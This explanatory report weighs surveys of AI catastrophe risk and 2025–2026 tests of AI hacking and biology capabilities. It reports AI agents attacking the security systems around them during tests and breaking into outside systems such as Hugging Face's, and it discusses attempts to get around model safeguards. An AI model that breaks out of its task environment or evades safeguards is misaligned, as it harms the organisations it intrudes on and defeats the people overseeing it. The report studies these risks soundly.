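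AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, although the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median risk was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, which leads Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, to conclude that the field can't agree on anything. Respondents were also split on which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

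These surveys give a first test of whether respondents see more risk when they expect the technology sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047, but the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. In the 2024 round, the date moved only five more years, to 2042, yet the median risk estimate doubled to 10%. If expected speed were the main cause of concern, the larger change in dates should have produced the larger rise in risk estimates. The doubling also overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them move up one step. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

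### Who answers, and what exactly they answer

AI Impacts sent its latest survey invitation to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws names from. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underestimate how robust the method is, partly because AI Impacts had described it too briefly.

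Self-selection can greatly change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly reworded version of the extinction question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. Interviews with people from the leading companies could fill the gap in AI Impacts' sample, but they have the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

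The wording of the question also affects survey results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers about extinction encourages them to see AI as an existential threat. In another study, more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. Both results can be true, since a person may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more from day to day about fake videos.

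Forecasts of speed are just as sensitive to how a question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to automate every occupation, and their median date was 2098. That was 56 years later than the median date for high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines doing every task better than people, which sounds much the same. A researcher could therefore count as expecting fast or slow progress, depending on the question.

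Definitions of catastrophe differ even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A catastrophic outcome meant about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Some hurricanes would meet that threshold, as would the botnet Amodei fears.

### Experts against superforecasters

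The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, compared two kinds of forecaster in a 2022 tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting events at most a few years away. According to Hadshar, participants went through four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

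The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests a more general disagreement about how easily civilisation could collapse, separate from how quickly AI improves.

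Very small probabilities are hard to state reliably. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. A framing effect of this kind was described in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. When the Institute surveyed the public, listing some rare events with their odds and asking for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from several per cent to less than one in a million. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than the public, but mostly for events that happen fairly often.

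Their record on AI is also poor. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who were the less worried group, expected slower progress at the time than the experts did.

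### Sceptics and worriers look for a deciding question

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why the groups disagreed, summarised in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in AI or existential risk, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. They discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about how likely an existential catastrophe was by 2100.

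The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the discussion. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

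The sceptics and the concerned participants both gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics started from how slowly societies usually change and how rarely disasters of this size happen, while the concerned participants gave more weight to how different it would be to share the world with machines more intelligent than people.

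The sceptics were much less confident that AI would turn out safely over a longer period. The study asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a huge fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this as one of the project's most surprising results. It means that much of the disagreement is about when the harm would happen. Sceptics can expect powerful AI this century and still think that people would not lose control of it for several more centuries, if ever.

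*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, describes it as an exploration of the limits of collaboration between people who disagree. The 22 participants were recruited because they disagreed, and they are too few to represent either side. The study is therefore better evidence about why informed people fail to persuade each other than about what either side believes.

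### The 2026 panel and its two scenarios

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes responses from 277 experts (among them computer scientists, economists and people in industry and think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the median forecasts.

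| AI-caused catastrophe by | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Superforecasters were again less worried than experts, but they no longer expected slower progress, so expected speed does not explain the gap in risk between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median year for artificial general intelligence of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and experts by 2030. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their forecast of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts did.

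LEAP also asked the same people to imagine different rates of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers about danger, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the answers about benefits, which come from the following month's survey.

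| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

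This forecast gives numbers and dates for both cures and catastrophes. In it, rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and about 12% to the length of an American life. Most people would probably accept that exchange for themselves if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. If it killed everyone, the expected gain and loss would be close even before counting future generations. The panel's question does not separate these cases. It also covers only deaths, though the median expert saw about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

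The scenarios do not isolate the effect of speed, because they describe what AI can do in 2030 and so differ in capability as well as rate of change. A world with such rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, such as fiercer competition between companies. Still, forecasters on both sides gave speed itself as a reason, since faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

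Outcomes will not soon show whose estimates of catastrophe are better. If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, the experts will have given that outcome a probability of 99.7% and the superforecasters 99.9%, which is almost no difference. Forecasts of capability can be scored sooner, and so far they have often been too low. In spring 2026, all three groups expected the 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of the year, but METR added a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. About a year later, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem.

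Experts who have underestimated the pace of progress should, by their own reasoning, give more weight to the rapid scenario. Doing so would raise their estimate for 2100 from about 5% to about 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The Institute at first reported this as experts seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. These are different claims, because an expert could be certain that progress would not be rapid and still expect a minority of panellists to judge it differently.

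### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about the arguments behind their views and found two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, much as Andreessen does, and the other saw it as an agent that people might be unable to control. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

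Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, Buterin's main reason for thinking that AI might kill everyone, though others may have known the idea without knowing its name. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Field concludes that a lack of knowledge about AI safety affects how people judge the risk, but worrying about AI may instead lead people to read about AI safety.

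The Institute's 2023 study suggests that ignorance does not fully explain the disagreement, since its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their views. Field's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as an agent may be more useful, because people could disagree about that even if they completely agreed on what AI will be able to do and when.

### How much of the disagreement is about speed

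The LEAP scenarios allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement in 2023 could have come from expectations about speed. The median expert's estimate of risk for 2100 was five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Suppose that in 2023 all the sceptics had been certain of slow progress and all the concerned participants had been certain of rapid progress. Persuading the sceptics that progress would be rapid would then have raised their estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%, still only about one thirty-third of the other group's 20%. The two groups' estimates were 7.4 doublings apart, and speed would account for 2.3 of those doublings, or just under a third.

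The true share is probably smaller, because both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The multiplier also comes from different people, who answered a question about mass deaths rather than existential catastrophe. But an error in the multiplier would have to be very large for speed to explain most of the gap.

Different views on whether AI can be controlled and how society would respond most likely explain the rest of the gap between superforecasters and experts. LEAP asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, compared with 62% for experts. Superforecasters therefore consider a serious AI failure at least as likely as experts do, but they are less likely to think one would ever kill hundreds of millions of people. Some forecasters explained that smaller disasters would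 lead governments to impose protective rules first. Like the resilience approach Narayanan and Kapoor propose, this works only if people survive the first serious failure.

A low estimate of risk may thus already assume a strong response. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that it is a mistake to use such forecasts to argue that regulation is unnecessary, since the forecasters may be calm partly because they expect governments to regulate.

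## Cyber and biological capabilities measured in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, but researchers can test whether AI systems are getting better at things that might cause one. They have concentrated on hacking and biological weapons. The tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do when given a task. They don't measure how often people try to cause harm with it or how much damage follows, and both could stay low while capability rises.

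### The growth of hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body founded in 2023, tested more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's, set at an 80% success rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over two years, the first rate gives an eightfold increase and the second about a 34-fold increase. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

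Like METR's test, AISI's is running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer tell how much more the model can do. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend up to February still looks fairly solid, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

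AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on ordinary software tasks, which is very close to its own figure for hacking. This is some of the best evidence that a benefit and a danger can follow the same trend. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing the program, so a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at hacking.

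### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack combines many steps across many machines, so AISI also builds simulated company networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

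The network was an easy target, with no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also planted a route for the models to find. It then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no planted route. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
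|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because GPT-6.2 Astra would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row if its true success rate were below about 78%. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

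The price of an attack also fell quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months later, and its median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar jump. The success rate on the company's easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels don't reliably predict how often a model will succeed.

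Zero Energy still differs from a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no human or automated security team responded to the attack. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than it had intended, though no login credentials.

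These conditions made the attack easier, but real networks have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

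### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI has its own scale for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. Its two main levels are High and Critical. A model is Critical for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
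- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High hacking capability in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, this was a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

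The two ratings came about seven months apart, but they don't give a growth rate, because the levels have no numerical distance between them and only the second rating was based on test results. The first was based on doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in those tests Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. AISI's results on Zero Energy also support the Critical rating.

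OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the model was rated Critical, having decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a high refusal rate isn't enough protection by itself, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI has other protections, including programs that monitor conversations and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

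Safeguards also have to stop a model from acting on its own. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A more capable model can therefore be better behaved, at least in the situations its developer tested. OpenAI designed the tests around a past incident, so they are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a new situation.

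### What defenders gained

Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The best controlled evidence comes from a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 70 flaws in software, and the seven finalist teams' AI systems found 54 of them (77%) and fixed 43. A year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws. The finalists also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* gives an average cost of $152 per fix.

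Governments have begun to use AI to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. In Britain, two pilot schemes helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 of them, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

AI companies can also give defenders a head start by letting them look for flaws with a tool that most attackers don't have. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

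The head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model without restrictions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. Anyone who downloads such a model can easily remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it. AISI cautions that the newer figure may not apply to the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

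Haigh assumes a lag of four to six months and expects free models comparable to Astra during 2027. Astra was released in September, so they would arrive between January and March. Four to six months is enough time to fix a program but very little for a hospital to replace an old computer system that no longer receives updates. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect systems they can't fix or monitor.

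### Which side gained more

An AI system could fix a flaw for $152 in DARPA's contest, and another could take over a simulated network for $168. Attack and defence may be unevenly matched despite these similar prices, because an attacker may need only one way in, while a defender with 1,000 flaws would pay $152,000 to fix them all at the contest price and would still have to find the flaws the AI had missed. But a software company can fix a flaw once for all customers who install the update.

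Counts of repaired flaws are no better as a measure. Fixing 1,000 flaws removes most of them if the government's systems contained 1,200, but only 1% if they contained 100,000. Security depends on how many flaws remain that an attacker can find, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the offence–defence balance.

A fairer comparison would have the same AI model attack and defend the same network, with equal budgets for each side. Researchers could then increase both budgets and see whether break-ins became more or less common. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations, which would make this experiment possible. The experiment would still not account for how slowly organisations install security fixes.

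Data from real networks could fill that gap. Defenders would be gaining if the average time organisations took to patch a flaw fell faster than the time attackers needed to exploit it. A fall in the share of attempted attacks that succeed would also be a good sign, even if attempts rose. For catastrophic risk, researchers would also have to examine the largest losses separately, because a good average can hide a rare disaster, as Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses shows.

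### Attempted attacks and actual damage

People have already tried to use AI for serious attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. This is evidence of intent and some success, but it doesn't measure how common such attacks are.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a sign of growing risk.

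ITPro reports that four versions of Claude also broke into outside systems. These cases involved real intrusions, so they provide stronger evidence that testing powerful models can itself be dangerous than a simulation would. None came close to a catastrophe. The NCSC concluded that developers need to oversee their systems as they run and that detecting such behaviour afterwards is not enough.

National statistics don't yet show damage rising with AI capability. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it supported 429 cases and classed 204 as nationally significant. If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, nationally significant incidents fell by about 60% while AI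 became much better at hacking.

An optimist could reasonably cite these numbers against the claim that higher test scores mean more harm, but the numbers don't show that defenders are winning. The NCSC's reporting year ended on 31 August, days before OpenAI released its first Critical model. The figures also cover only Britain and miss some attacks because victims don't always report them.

They don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, either. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack that disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but one case can't make up for the missing data. The British government is considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, told ITPro that the plans have no timetable and place no obligation on AI developers.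 Without such reports, researchers will know much less about how people use AI than about its capabilities in simulations.

The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports a November warning from the NCSC, which forecasts that criminals will very probably use AI-powered ransomware against essential services by 2028. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years and that attackers can now find on a much larger scale. His explanation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, because organisations already know how to fix most of those weaknesses. But their long delay in fixing them suggests that resilience is hard to achieve.

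### The biology trial

The danger from biology is harder to measure because the work takes place in a laboratory. A model may give an excellent written answer that a beginner still can't put into practice. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus.

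The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Of the roughly 77 people in each group, four (5.2%) did so with AI and five (6.6%) without it.

About 95% of the people with AI failed, which is evidence against the claim that the models of the time let any untrained person do such work. AI may still have helped, since the group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making people about a quarter less likely to succeed, having no effect, or more than doubling their chances.

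So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a large effect. If AI really doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The models are also old by the field's standards, since Hong and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four months since then, it has grown about 16-fold. Nobody knows whether help with laboratory work has improved nearly as fast. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells, but doing it takes practice and physical skill. A newer model might, however, be much better at working out why an experiment failed from a photograph or description, which may be the help a beginner needs most.

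No comparable laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have appeared by late 2026. A repeat of the 2025 trial with the same tasks and newer models would be the most useful evidence, especially if it had several hundred participants. If the new group with AI did no better than the old one, Andreessen and other sceptics would have good evidence that laboratory skill is still the main obstacle. A clear improvement would provide the first measured trend in biological danger.

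### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers have had to make decisions without that evidence. OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that could give people with only basic training meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching this level, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex and other recent models as High.

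Treating a model as High is consistent with the trial's result, because it only means that OpenAI takes the precautions required at that level. A company may want those precautions if there is a 10% chance that a model can help a beginner make a weapon, and a trial that finds no significant difference may not rule out a chance of that size.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced actors are a different group from the people in the trial. A state laboratory already has trained staff and equipment, so good advice could be more useful to it than to a beginner who can't carry the advice out. Amodei's main fear about biological weapons, however,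 concerns beginners.

Both companies test their own models and decide for themselves whether one has crossed a threshold, although they have a commercial interest in the result. AISI's work gives the public an independent check on claims about hacking, and claims about biological capabilities need a similar check.

### One model with two names

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Having two versions is useful in biology, for example, because a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a dangerous virus may also stop a scientist designing a vaccine against it. The developer can block both people, help both, or find out who is asking.

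With this choice, Anthropic treats one capability as a benefit for some users and a danger from others. The choice also makes it easy to judge benefits and risks on different versions of the model. Someone who estimates how quickly AI will cure diseases will probably have in mind a model that answers every question a biologist asks, while someone who argues that AI is safe may point to a version that refuses many of those questions. An honest forecaster would use the same version for both, or say how many scientists will have the less restricted one and how well the developer can keep everyone else from using it.
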